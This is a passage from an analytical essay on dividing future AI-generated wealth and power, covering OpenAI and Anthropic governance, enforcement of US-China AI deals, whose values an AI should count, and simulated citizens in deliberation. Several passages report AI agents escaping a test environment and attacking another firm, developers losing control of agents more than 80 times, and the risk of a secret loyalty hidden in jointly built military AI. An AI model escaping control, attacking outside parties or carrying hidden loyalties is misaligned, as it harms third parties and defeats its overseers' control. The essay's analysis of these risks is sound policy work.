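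OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds some ways to monitor the company. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or in who controls it. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. A San Francisco court would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

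These terms are more enforceable than a promise in a blog post, but the nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares that its board may decide to give up. California would have 21 days to respond, but the agreement doesn't give it an express veto. The nonprofit may also leave its formal powers unused. Robert Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

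California has since shown that it is willing to take OpenAI to court. In November 2026, it sued both the Foundation and the company after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another firm. The two claims rest on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state wants court orders, the surrender of any wrongful profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. No court has ruled yet.

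The state also has money at stake. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to keeping its headquarters in the state. An enforcer that depends on a company's success may hesitate to penalize it severely.

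### Was it a broken promise?

OpenAI said in 2019 that it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, and it capped investors' returns to ensure this. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz recalls Altman's remark that OpenAI might capture all the future value within humanity's reach, and that one group of investors should not have it.

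A simplified example shows what the nonprofit exchanged. Suppose all the investors together had put in $1 billion with a cap of 100 times.

| Total the company eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

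The nonprofit does better with the shares than with the cap if OpenAI is moderately successful, but worse if OpenAI is extremely successful. Lower caps for later investors would have favoured the nonprofit sooner, while the warrant makes up some of the difference if OpenAI is extremely successful. Mowshowitz thinks most of OpenAI's potential profit lies in futures where it makes more than $1 trillion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

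In OpenAI's defence, it had openly reserved the right to change the structure. The nonprofit received something valuable in return and no longer has to wait for extraordinary success before it gets any money. Keeping the cap might also have left less to share, if investors would not have financed the company under it.

Altman's point about competition is less convincing. If rivals make enormous returns unlikely, keeping the cap would have cost investors little. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* takes the cap's removal as a sign that investors expect very high returns.

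Nobody has shown in court that OpenAI broke a legal obligation by removing the cap. But the critics are right in the sense that OpenAI gave up the part of its promise that would have mattered most if it won the AI race, and the public had no vote on the exchange.

Vox argued in 2023 that AI companies should make such pledges before they have a windfall to fight for. OpenAI made its pledge early but still removed the cap before there was a windfall to share. A pledge would be safer if changing it required the consent of an independent body that stood to lose from the change.

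### Deals over wealth that doesn't exist yet

Individuals might also want to make deals about the future. In one of Forethought's examples, Beth promises to pay Bill if governments allow private ownership of resources in space by 2060, and Bill promises to pay her if they don't. Bill cares more than Beth does about owning a lot, so he accepts more risk and she gets more security. Whether either could collect the payment depends on how governments hand out the resources.

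If governments auction them, Beth and Bill can each place $10,000 in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it until the outcome is clear. The winner gets the full $20,000 and can buy twice as much at the auction. Such auctions are plausible. People treated the first serious proposal to auction radio frequencies as a joke, but the first such auction in the United States raised more than $600 million.

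Now suppose the government instead gives every citizen a certificate for a share of the stars, and each turns out to be worth $10 million. The $20,000 in escrow hardly matters any more. For a deal on the right scale, Beth would have had to promise Bill part of her certificate before it existed, when no third party could have held it.

A court might not enforce that promise. In most common-law countries, including the United States and Britain, people generally can't transfer a right to income from a contract that nobody has made yet. Even when the income is certain, the law limits how much of it people can sign away, to protect them from themselves. The deal is attractive because it is uncertain whether the government will distribute anything, but Forethought concludes that courts today would not recognise a deal that depends on that uncertainty.

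The Windfall Clause avoids part of this difficulty because a company promises to pay a debt out of its own profits, and courts favor promises to charities. Beth could similarly promise Bill a sum that depends on her future wealth. But courts can release people from extremely one-sided contracts, and by then Beth would have a good lawyer to argue for her release.

Governments might also ban people from selling their shares of space resources, or might keep the resources in common ownership. Beth and Bill could then trade only political influence. Most democracies ban selling votes, although Americans may in effect swap them. With a secret ballot, neither Beth nor Bill could check how the other had voted.

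An AI could help with some of these deals by acting as arbitrator. Beth and Bill could choose the model, the exact question and the date in advance, so that neither could later dispute who had won. This would settle who owes what, but if Beth has her $10 million and refuses to hand any over, Bill would still need a court or some other way to make her pay.

### Keeping two great powers in step

No court could force the United States or China to share. States often keep agreements to protect their reputations or avoid sanctions, but these incentives would matter little to a state that could take control of nearly everything by breaking an agreement.

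One of Forethought's proposals is for both powers to grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches. Suppose each gains 3 a year while both keep the deal. A power that cheats gains 5 in the first year, but its rival then retaliates and it gains only 1 a year afterwards. If each year's gains count for δ times as much as the previous year's, keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when

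3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which is true if δ is at least 0.5. Any power that cares at least half as much about next year as about this year should therefore keep the deal. But if a single breach is decisive and brings 5 every year from then on, cheating is better however patient the power is.

Arms control is the closest precedent. The Soviet Union and the United States limited their nuclear arsenals in the SALT and START treaties, and checked compliance with satellites and, later, inspections on the ground. They also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences and so kept both sides vulnerable to retaliation. Neither could expect to attack without being struck back. An AI agreement might similarly leave each power able to disable the other's AI systems. A power would then need a much larger lead before breaking the deal was worth the risk.

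The comparison also shows why a deal over AI would be harder to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, and a few hidden missiles make little difference between arsenals of thousands. They can also find large data centres, but they can't learn what the chips are computing by counting them. If one side secretly discovers a training method that gets twice as much from each chip, it has in effect doubled its computing power without adding any chips. Forethought accepts that a power might secretly acquire what it needs to break away. Even a treaty that both sides can verify may not last. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

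The powers could instead agree on less at a time. A first agreement might cover only the resources they expect to use within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. (An expiry date can also protect the parties from a deal they come to regret.)

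The agreement's weak point is its renewal. If one side has become a strong favourite by then, Nash's bargaining rule would give it most of the resources, even if the first agreement split everything equally. This gives each side a reason to race for the stronger position as the deadline approaches, so the first agreement may collapse before it expires.

### Using AI to enforce the deal

A power could also make its threat of retaliation more believable by putting an AI in charge of it, with instructions to respond to any breach even if the power's leaders would rather back down. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system served a similar purpose by preparing to launch nuclear missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. An AI could respond to smaller breaches with smaller penalties. Each power could even give an AI the means to damage that power's own economy or armed forces if its government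 broke the deal.

But the other side has to believe that the system works as described. The United States could tell China that its AI will punish an American breach, while secretly keeping a way to switch it off. Inspecting the system might also reveal military secrets. And an AI that mistook an accident for a breach could start the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

The two powers could also build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military that is controlled by AI systems and strong enough to stop either side from breaking the deal. No such force has ever existed between great powers, and each side would have a strong incentive to capture it. Forethought hopes that AI could prevent this, because both sides could help design the controlling systems and check them for tampering. But if one side hid a secret loyalty in those systems, it would control a military strong enough to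 overpower the other.

Finally, the powers could make themselves depend on each other. Members of the European Union gradually merged their trade policy and competition rules, and many also adopted a common currency, partly to make war between them less likely. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop the most advanced AI jointly. Neither could then pull ahead with its own project, unless it ran one in secret. Joint development would also give both sides' engineers access to the technology, so one side might copy the AI and leave. Merging other functions first would give each side more to lose by leaving, but Europe's integration took decades.

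| Mechanism | Closest example so far | Does it need AI whose behaviour both sides can check? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in step, with retaliation | Nuclear arms control with inspections | Not for limits on data centres, but probably for limits on what the AI can do |
| Agreements renewed in stages | Antarctic Treaty | No |
| AI that binds its own side | Dead Hand, a much cruder system | Yes |
| Jointly built enforcer | None between great powers | Yes |
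| Merged functions | European Union | No |
| Jointly developed AI | None between rival great powers | Yes |

The mechanisms that could restrain a power after it had gained a large lead require checkable AI, and nobody can rely on them yet. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If a developer can't control its own agents during testing, a rival government with far less access has little reason to trust an AI agent with control of an army.

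The powers could combine several mechanisms, for example by limiting and inspecting data centres now while they develop ways to check each other's AI. This would work only if the checks were ready before either side gained a decisive lead. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could hold, but is more hopeful than not. It also warns that leaders may find the most promising methods too strange or untested to stake their country's future on.

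## Who gets a seat, and how much weight does it carry?

A deal between two great powers could leave out almost everyone it affects, even if both sides keep it. Someone must name the parties before a bargaining rule can divide anything among them, and choose the weights before a moral parliament can allocate seats. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) identifies three choices that the designers of any AI that combines many people's values must make: who has *standing*, the entitlement to have one's interests or values counted in a collective decision; how to measure those people's values; and how to combine the measurements.

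### Three choices that come before the bargain

Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to go from its passengers, who want to arrive early, while everyone else lives with the pollution. Baum cites a study in which a car's energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on its programming. A designer who records only what passengers do denies standing to everyone outside the car, perhaps without noticing.

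How an AI measures people's values can change the result even when everyone agrees on who counts. Suppose one passenger is an environmentalist who drives fast. The car will speed if it copies her driving but slow down if it asks her how people ought to drive, and either could reflect her real view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. Their estimated discount rates ran from −6%, at which later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains are worth nothing. Much of the spread seems to come from differences in the researchers' methods.

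A designer who asks what people would want after long reflection still has to decide whether an AI should use those values or the ones people held before reflecting, since the two can differ. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned his way to the view that having children is always wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

Choosing between Nash's rule and a vote doesn't solve every problem with combining the measurements. Some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person says nobody may ever pollute beyond a limit and another says nobody may ever restrict driving, an AI that records both views as infinitely strong can't weigh them against each other. If it caps their strength, it misrepresents both people. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had a simpler problem, which was that it learned from every message it received, so a small group of persistent users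 taught it to be obscene. Counting each person once might have prevented that.

### Why the parties can't choose the parties

Suppose an island of 100 people will soon have one powerful AI. Ten engineers and 20 traders are racing to build it, and the other 70 people are farmers who cannot build one. The islanders could vote on whether the farmers should have a say. If only the engineers and traders vote, they may refuse by 30 to 0, but if everyone votes, the farmers win by 70 to 30. Either result would support the choice of voters that produced it, so neither shows who should have been allowed to vote.

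Baum calls this the problem of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote", and gives the example of women in the United States, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Gabriel accepts the point. A designer can't avoid the problem by telling the AI to work out who should count, because the designer would first have to tell the AI whose opinions to consult.

Designers who build in a single moral theory still have to decide who counts. For a utilitarian AI, they must decide whether to include the happiness of animals and of people not yet born. Baum concludes that these decisions can matter more than whether the AI combines people's values at all. Combining values reduces how much designers impose their own, but they still have to justify separately whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

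### Four ways to set the weights

Once the islanders agree that all three groups count, they could weight each group by its bargaining power, its headcount, how likely its moral view is to be correct, or its stake in the project, which might mean what it contributed or what it risks.

Suppose the engineers have a 60% chance of winning the race and the traders 40%. The engineers want the AI to pursue knowledge, the traders want wealth, and the farmers want to protect the land. A philosopher they consult gives these views probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The engineers have paid 50% of the cost of the AI, the traders 40% and the farmers 10%. If the AI fails badly, 1 engineer, 5 traders and 44 farmers will lose their livelihoods. The table shows how many of 100 seats each group would receive.

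| Basis for the weights | Engineers (10 people) | Traders (20 people) | Farmers (70 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Headcount | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Credence in each moral view | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Contribution | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Risk borne | 2 | 10 | 88 |

The farmers could have no seats or 88, even though nothing about the islanders has changed. Contribution and risk both seem to measure a group's stake, but they give opposite results here because the people who pay for the AI are not the ones who would suffer most if it failed.

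Weighting groups by headcount is the easiest rule to apply, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whose values are better. But anyone who can change how many people are in each group can change the result. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people who wanted to influence an AI built on society's aggregated values could even try to alter the makeup of society, through fertility policy or genocide.

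Weighting views by credence makes sense only if moral questions have correct answers. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, compares two ordinary disagreements. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken, so they need a compromise. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, one of them is wrong, and an AI should treat their opinions as evidence. Robinson argues that it isn't obvious which approach suits a moral disagreement. If views are evidence, 70 farmers who all learned theirs from one teacher might count for little more than the teacher alone. Somebody also has to supply the probabilities, and the engineers and farmers would probably choose different philosophers to do it.

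Weighting by risk fits the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. But the groups will disagree about the risks, especially if a higher estimate brings more seats. Contribution is easier to measure in money, but the farmers could object that they fed the engineers and that the AI learned from what they wrote.

### Should power count?

The argument for considering power when allocating seats is that a deal needs the agreement of any group able to block it. If the engineers would rather race than hold 10 seats, an allocation that is fair on paper doesn't help the farmers.

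This argument shows only that power sets a minimum that each strong group must receive. The islanders could divide the rest by another rule. Suppose the prize is 10,000 units, each losing group gets 1, and everyone has the logarithmic utility from Forethought's model. The engineers' 60% chance of winning is then worth only 251 guaranteed units to them, and the traders' 40% chance is worth 40. Dividing the prize by headcount would give them 1,000 and 2,000 units, so both should prefer it to the race. The engineers would keep preferring it until their chance of winning passed 75%. If utility were linear instead, the engineers and traders would need about 6,000 and 4,000 units, which would leave nothing for the farmers.

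Instead of racing, the engineers and traders could make a deal with each other and share the whole prize. They would accept weighting by headcount only if a law, their consciences or their dependence on the farmers' work prevented them from leaving the farmers out.

Under a pure power rule, groups with nothing to offer get nothing, however many people they include or however much they need. The rule also gives every group a reason to gather strength before the talks begin. It requires forecasting how much each group could grow, because that potential is part of the group's power. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild animal suffering is small now but could become much larger, so he would not accept a compromise that reflected only its present size.

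### Those who cannot bargain

People in countries without advanced AI can say what they want, though they may have no way to make anyone listen. Others can't take part at all. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and elections exclude them. Future people can't answer a survey. A designer could observe animals or scan their brains, but would have to guess their wishes from the results.

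Robots already manage livestock on some farms. Baum suggests that if these robots learned their values only from farm managers, they might treat animals more callously than human farmhands do. If the robots also learned from the animals, they might find ways to reduce suffering without reducing output or, in an extreme case, conclude that the animals should go free.

Trustees could vote on behalf of those who can't. But the people or animals a trustee represents can't correct or dismiss her, and rival trustees may disagree completely. In Tomasik's race, the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists could both claim to speak for wild animals while voting in opposite ways. These problems become more serious as trustees cast more of the votes. If the islanders expect ten more generations of 100 people and count each person equally, future people hold 91% of the votes, and whoever casts those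 votes controls the island's decisions. The US Constitution of 1787 gave a cruel example of counting people without giving them a say. It counted three fifths of enslaved people when dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states, which gave more seats to the states that enslaved them.

A guaranteed minimum share would limit how far a group can be neglected and how much power its trustees have. The islanders could reserve 10% of the land for animals, whatever anyone's bargaining power. Baum mentions the US Senate, where every state has two seats regardless of its population, a compromise that protected the small states. But those states had delegates at the convention who could refuse to join, which animals cannot do. Minimum shares also depend on where people draw the lines between groups. If each recognised group gets 10%, farmers who split into wheat growers and rice growers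 get 20%.

The remaining possibility is that people with power will care about those without it. In a bargain weighted by power, animals count only if this happens. If six of the ten engineers cared mainly about animals, animal welfare would have 36 of the 100 seats, but it would have none if those six were farmers. Parents usually look after their children's interests, but people care less about distant generations. Someone who discounts the future by 3% a year gives a harm in 100 years about 5% of the weight of the same harm today.

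AI systems may one day have interests of their own, but unlike members of the other groups, they can be copied by anyone with enough computing power. A single AI with one vote on the island would have about 1% of the total, but 900 copies would have 90%. Baum points out that excluding AIs merely because they would outvote humans would resemble apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. Yet including them could let them decide everything. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody should build AIs that deserve standing. This would avoid the dilemma, though Baum notes that it might mean giving up the most capable systems.

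Giving all copies of an AI one shared vote would stop its owner from gaining a majority by making more copies, but it would be unfair if the copies later developed different interests. Those interests would also be hard to measure. Baum suggests reading an AI's values from its source code, but the behaviour of today's models depends on billions of learned numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Asking the AI would not settle the matter, because its developer could have influenced its answer through training and might then in effect be casting the AI's vote.

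### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

A developer might try to use a language model as a cheaper trustee by describing a thousand citizens to it, having it play each of them in a debate, and treating the result as the public's opinion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach against real Koreans.

In the first test, 640 simulated citizens answered eight policy questions from national surveys. Simulated groups differed from the corresponding real groups by an average of 29 percentage points. For example, every simulated citizen preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, while only 61% of real respondents did. When one real group supported a policy more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ties in the rest. Giving each simulated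 citizen a life story in addition to an age, sex, education and region did not reduce the error.

The simulated citizens also debated in groups of six, responding to each other's arguments, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. But in a control test where each wrote without seeing what the others said, five of the six models produced nearly the same final balance of opinion as the debates did. Most of the apparent persuasion therefore didn't depend on anyone else's arguments.

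For the last test, Jang and colleagues used a deliberation that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each model, they created 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents and had them debate the same question. The table shows what percentage of those who took a side wanted construction to resume.

| Stage | Real panel | Lowest to highest of the six models |
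|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| After reading or hearing both sides | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After deliberating | 59% | 31% to 49% |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, but agents from all six models ended with a majority for stopping. This happened even though all six models correctly stated the panel's decision when Jang and colleagues asked them directly.

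The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The real participants had three days with experts and moderators, while the agents read short summaries and spoke three times each. The agents also had only five facts about the people they represented. But the errors were already large before any debate began. Jang and colleagues warn against using simulated participants in place of the public in policy decisions, but suggest that the simulations might help people find arguments they had overlooked.

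Researchers could detect these errors because real Koreans had answered the same questions. A model representing people born in 2200 or a flock of hens might be just as wrong without anyone finding out, because there would be no real answers to compare with the model's.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the company's fund might pay "specific populations". If it does, choosing them will mean deciding who has standing. Sultan and Shah reported that Anthropic will own the fund and said it would explain the governance later. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* that the fund will hold Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares carry no votes except where the law requires them.

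Control of the fund therefore depends on control of Anthropic. The seven founders hold their 50.1% of the votes through one special share, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use it. If a simple majority decides, four founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors, is meant to balance this power. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of its directors on its own, but the fourth needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The founders may therefore be able to keep the trust from filling the seat that gives it a majority.

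The people the trust is supposed to protect don't choose the trustees. Anthropic says existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. Outsiders can't easily check the current terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, notes that the trust agreement was not public.

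As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors must therefore consider those people's interests, but they decide how much weight to give them. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

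The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger formal position than Anthropic's trust because it can replace all the company's directors, but its board still overlaps with the company's. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for people who sit on both not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Two exceptions to this overlap are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The committee can stop a release, but Sam Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

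OpenAI's history suggests that formal seats may not be enough to enforce a decision. In November 2023 the board fired Altman. An independent review found that the directors acted because trust had broken down, not over AI safety. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The employees and investors had no board majority, but their bargaining power outweighed the directors' legal authority because OpenAI could not easily do without them.

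### Should elected bodies decide instead?

Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, who worked on the veil of ignorance experiments, wrote in *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023) that everyone affected by AI should have a say in its principles. They added that experiments like theirs can't settle those principles without "democratically legitimate avenues". Elected legislatures have clear advantages over a company's board. Voters can remove legislators, and laws apply to every company in the country, including those that have made no commitments. Rules about who may vote also already exist.

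But most of the people a powerful AI would affect live outside any one electorate. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and their legislature could tax AI companies heavily and spend everything at home. Private promises can be just as narrow. Sultan and Shah report that Elon Musk plans to give a share of his company to "every kid in America", which leaves out most of the world's children. When Delaware's attorney general negotiated with OpenAI on behalf of "all of humanity", only the state's roughly one million residents had been able to vote for that official.

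A world assembly would include more people, but somebody would first have to decide how to divide the votes. With one vote per country, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would have as much say as India's 1.4 billion. With one vote per person, India and China would together have more than a third of the total. Children, animals and future people would still depend on others to vote on their behalf.

Most affected people live outside any one country, which is a good reason not to let a single country's legislature decide for the world. There is even more reason not to leave the decision to seven founders or a foundation's board, who answer to far fewer people. Legislatures could set the rules within their own borders and use treaties to reserve a minimum share for everyone else. The countries with advanced AI would still have to agree to those treaties, so people in other countries would depend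 on those governments' goodwill unless they had something to offer in return.

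## Should a division be settled early or left open?

A treaty to divide future resources could take years to negotiate, and a government that thinks its AI companies are about to pull ahead may prefer to wait. Forethought argues that both sides should hurry, because the gains from a deal tend to shrink as the race goes on.

### Why delay shrinks the surplus

In the earlier model, two powers with logarithmic utility race for 10,000 units. The surplus is what remains of those units after each power receives its certainty equivalent.

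It assumes that today's odds are the best estimate of tomorrow's. If both powers expected the favourite's chance of winning to rise from 80% to 85% next month, they would already put it at 85%. News can still move the odds, but neither power can predict in which direction.

The surplus is largest at even odds and falls more steeply as the odds become more lopsided. It is 9,353 units when the favourite has a 70% chance, 8,409 at 80% and 6,016 at 90%. A move from 80% to 70% adds 944 units, while a move from 80% to 90% removes 2,392. If the two moves are equally likely over the next year, the surplus will fall by 724 units on average. The curve bends downward everywhere, so delay reduces the expected surplus whatever the starting odds.

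### Why the leader may hold out

The favourite may still do better by waiting. Suppose the powers always split the surplus equally. With an 80% chance of winning, the favourite would get 5,789 units from a deal today. Next year it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, and it values that gamble at about 6,091 guaranteed units. The underdog would get 4,211 today. Next year it would get either 4,692 or 3,011, a gamble it values at only 3,759, so it would rather sign now.

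The underdog can solve this by offering the favourite more than half of the surplus. If it gives the favourite 6,150 units today and keeps 3,850, both do better than they would by waiting.

These figures also suggest that a short delay harms the two powers less than the fall in the surplus implies. They would still have all 10,000 units to share next year. The surplus falls mostly because the favourite's alternative to a deal improves, which changes each side's share. Together they lose certainty about the terms, which is worth only about 151 units to them. They lose much more if they wait until one side has won outright.

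### What the argument assumes

To settle early, the powers must agree on each side's chance of winning the race. Suppose each expects a secret project to raise its own chance from 50% to 70%. Each then expects 5,308 units from a later deal, and no division of 10,000 can give both that much today. Both must also believe that racing would leave one of them with nearly everything, because a government that expects a lasting balance of power sees little to insure against.

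If both sides have linear values, they lose nothing by delaying, at least in this model, because any surplus is then the same whatever the odds.

The model also leaves out anything that improves with time, such as inspection methods. Suppose a power thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will break a deal signed today and leave it with 1 unit. An even split is then worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 388 or so units. If another year of work on inspections cut the risk to 10%, the split would be worth about 2,130. That gain is far larger than the loss from a year's delay, provided neither side is likely to win during the year.

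### Deals that only uncertainty makes possible

Some deals become impossible once the outcome is known, because there is no longer any risk to trade. Before the harvest, for example, a farmer can sell wheat at a fixed price to a speculator, who takes on the risk in return for a higher average profit.

People could insure each other in the same way over how large future resources will be. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal probability. Annie has linear values, so her prospects are worth 55 units to her. Bob has logarithmic utility, so his are worth only 31.6 to him. He promises her 30 units if resources are plentiful, and she promises him 8 if they aren't. These promises raise the value of her prospects to 66 units and the value of his to 35.5.

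Some groups could bet on which moral view reflection will support. Ava might care much more about having resources if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts regardless of what anyone thinks, while Ben cares equally either way. They could agree that Ava gets a larger share if realism is true and Ben gets a larger share if it is false. An AI arbitrator that had passed tests of fairness and rigour could settle the bet, but they would have to trust its developer, whose training could have shaped the verdict.

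The gains from such bets are limited. In the earlier example, Ava thought there was a 10% chance that resources would do 100 times as much good as usual, and trading with Ben nearly doubled her expected impact, from 545 to about 1,040. She couldn't do much better, because he had only 50 units to sell.

In a large market, she could sell all 50 units that she would hold in the ordinary case. At fair odds, each buys nine units in the 10% case, so she would hold 500 there and nothing otherwise. Her expected impact would be 0.1 × 100 × 500 = 5,000, or 9.2 times what she started with. In general, her impact grows by a factor of

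*m*/(*qm* + 1 − *q*),

where *q* is the probability of the important case and *m* is how many times more resources matter in it. Even if *m* were a million, the gain would be just under tenfold, because a fair bet at 10% odds can't pay more than ten times the stake. Two great powers that own about half of everything each can only double their holdings, so moral bets give them much less reason to hurry than the risk of total defeat does.

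### What people might regret

Forethought worries more about people who later realise they should never have agreed to a deal than about people who lose a fair bet, who haven't necessarily made a mistake. A woman might sell her claim to a star because she can't imagine what she would do with it, then later think of many uses. If AI does nearly all paid work by then, she can't earn the money to buy it back. Societies stop children from signing long-term employment contracts for a similar reason.

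An early compromise can also preserve the moral mistakes of the people who make it. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, so a treaty from that year dividing the world's farmland would probably have included no protection against it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many groups overcame past injustices partly by protesting and striking, which chickens can't do. Future developers could design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain, and if creating them is wrong, nobody at today's negotiations is likely to object.

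Timing also affects how much each side demands. People with diminishing returns are easy to satisfy now, so bargaining rules give them less. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the same people may have linear values once they are very rich, and they might then regret accepting a small share. But if both sides waited until their values were linear, they might have nothing left to gain from a deal.

### Will people come to agree?

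Waiting would be more attractive if people's values were likely to converge, since a society that agreed on what to do with the stars wouldn't need to divide them. Past moral progress gives some reason to hope for convergence. Most countries have abolished slavery, and even dictatorships now tend to call themselves democracies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this shows much about the future. People who grew up with modern values will approve of the changes that produced those values. The changes might also have gone differently if another side had won the Second World War. Liberal values may have spread partly because they helped industrial economies grow, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its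 president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Superintelligent advisers could settle many factual disputes, but people may not ask to have their basic values questioned. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. Other people might not want to follow the advice. For example, a man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that years of ethical reflection would persuade him to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

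Altruistic people might gradually gain influence because they save more for the future. However, selfish or fanatical people can be just as patient. And if the most important decisions come soon, patient people of any kind will have gained little influence by then.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's broadest argument applies whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct view may be so strange that people avoid learning it, or learn it and don't care. If realism is false, there is no external fact to lead people to the same answer, so they would agree only if they all made the same choices about how to reflect, such as how far to trust their intuitions when these conflict with a simple theory.

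These reasons make full agreement look unlikely, but they don't rule it out. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence were possible, because they think people can do the most good if it is. This favours deals that let each side change its mind about how to use its share. A treaty that divided galaxies between two powers would allow this, as long as it didn't also fix what each galaxy was for.

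Some people would rather not divide anything yet. In the replies to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, an online summary of Forethought's essay, one reader proposes that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligence that pursues "the good". This would depend heavily on the two countries agreeing about what is good. Another reader would prefer them to agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely. If both sides kept to it, this would give people time to reflect without letting either side pull ahead.

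### Russia's vouchers

Russia's privatisation in the 1990s is a warning about asking people to trade claims they can't yet value. From October 1992, about 150 million Russians could each pay 25 roubles, or 5 cents, for a voucher that they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993). Vouchers traded for less than $10 during the first auctions, which implied that all of Russian industry was worth only $5 billion to $10 billion, about as much as one large American company.

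Forethought writes that most people sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, which seems to be an exaggeration. In a poll of 1,201 Russians reported in The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher*, 30% had sold theirs and 46% had invested them, while the rest had given them away or done nothing. The sale price depended heavily on timing, from as little as 3,600 roubles in the summer of 1993 to as much as 42,000 the following March, though inflation explains part of the difference. Investing was also risky. The newspaper's *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* described unlicensed funds that collapsed while their directors disappeared with the money.

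Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2018), in *From Soviets to oligarchs*, estimate that the top 1% received 4 to 5% of income in the Soviet period and 20 to 25% in recent decades. The vouchers were only one cause of this rise in inequality. In 78% of companies that had registered for privatisation by July 1993, workers chose a plan that let them and their managers buy 51% of the shares cheaply, which gave them voting control from the start. In 1995 and 1996 the government also gave favoured bidders stakes in 12 large companies in return for loans, although Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, finds that this explains only a small part of the rise in wealth inequality.

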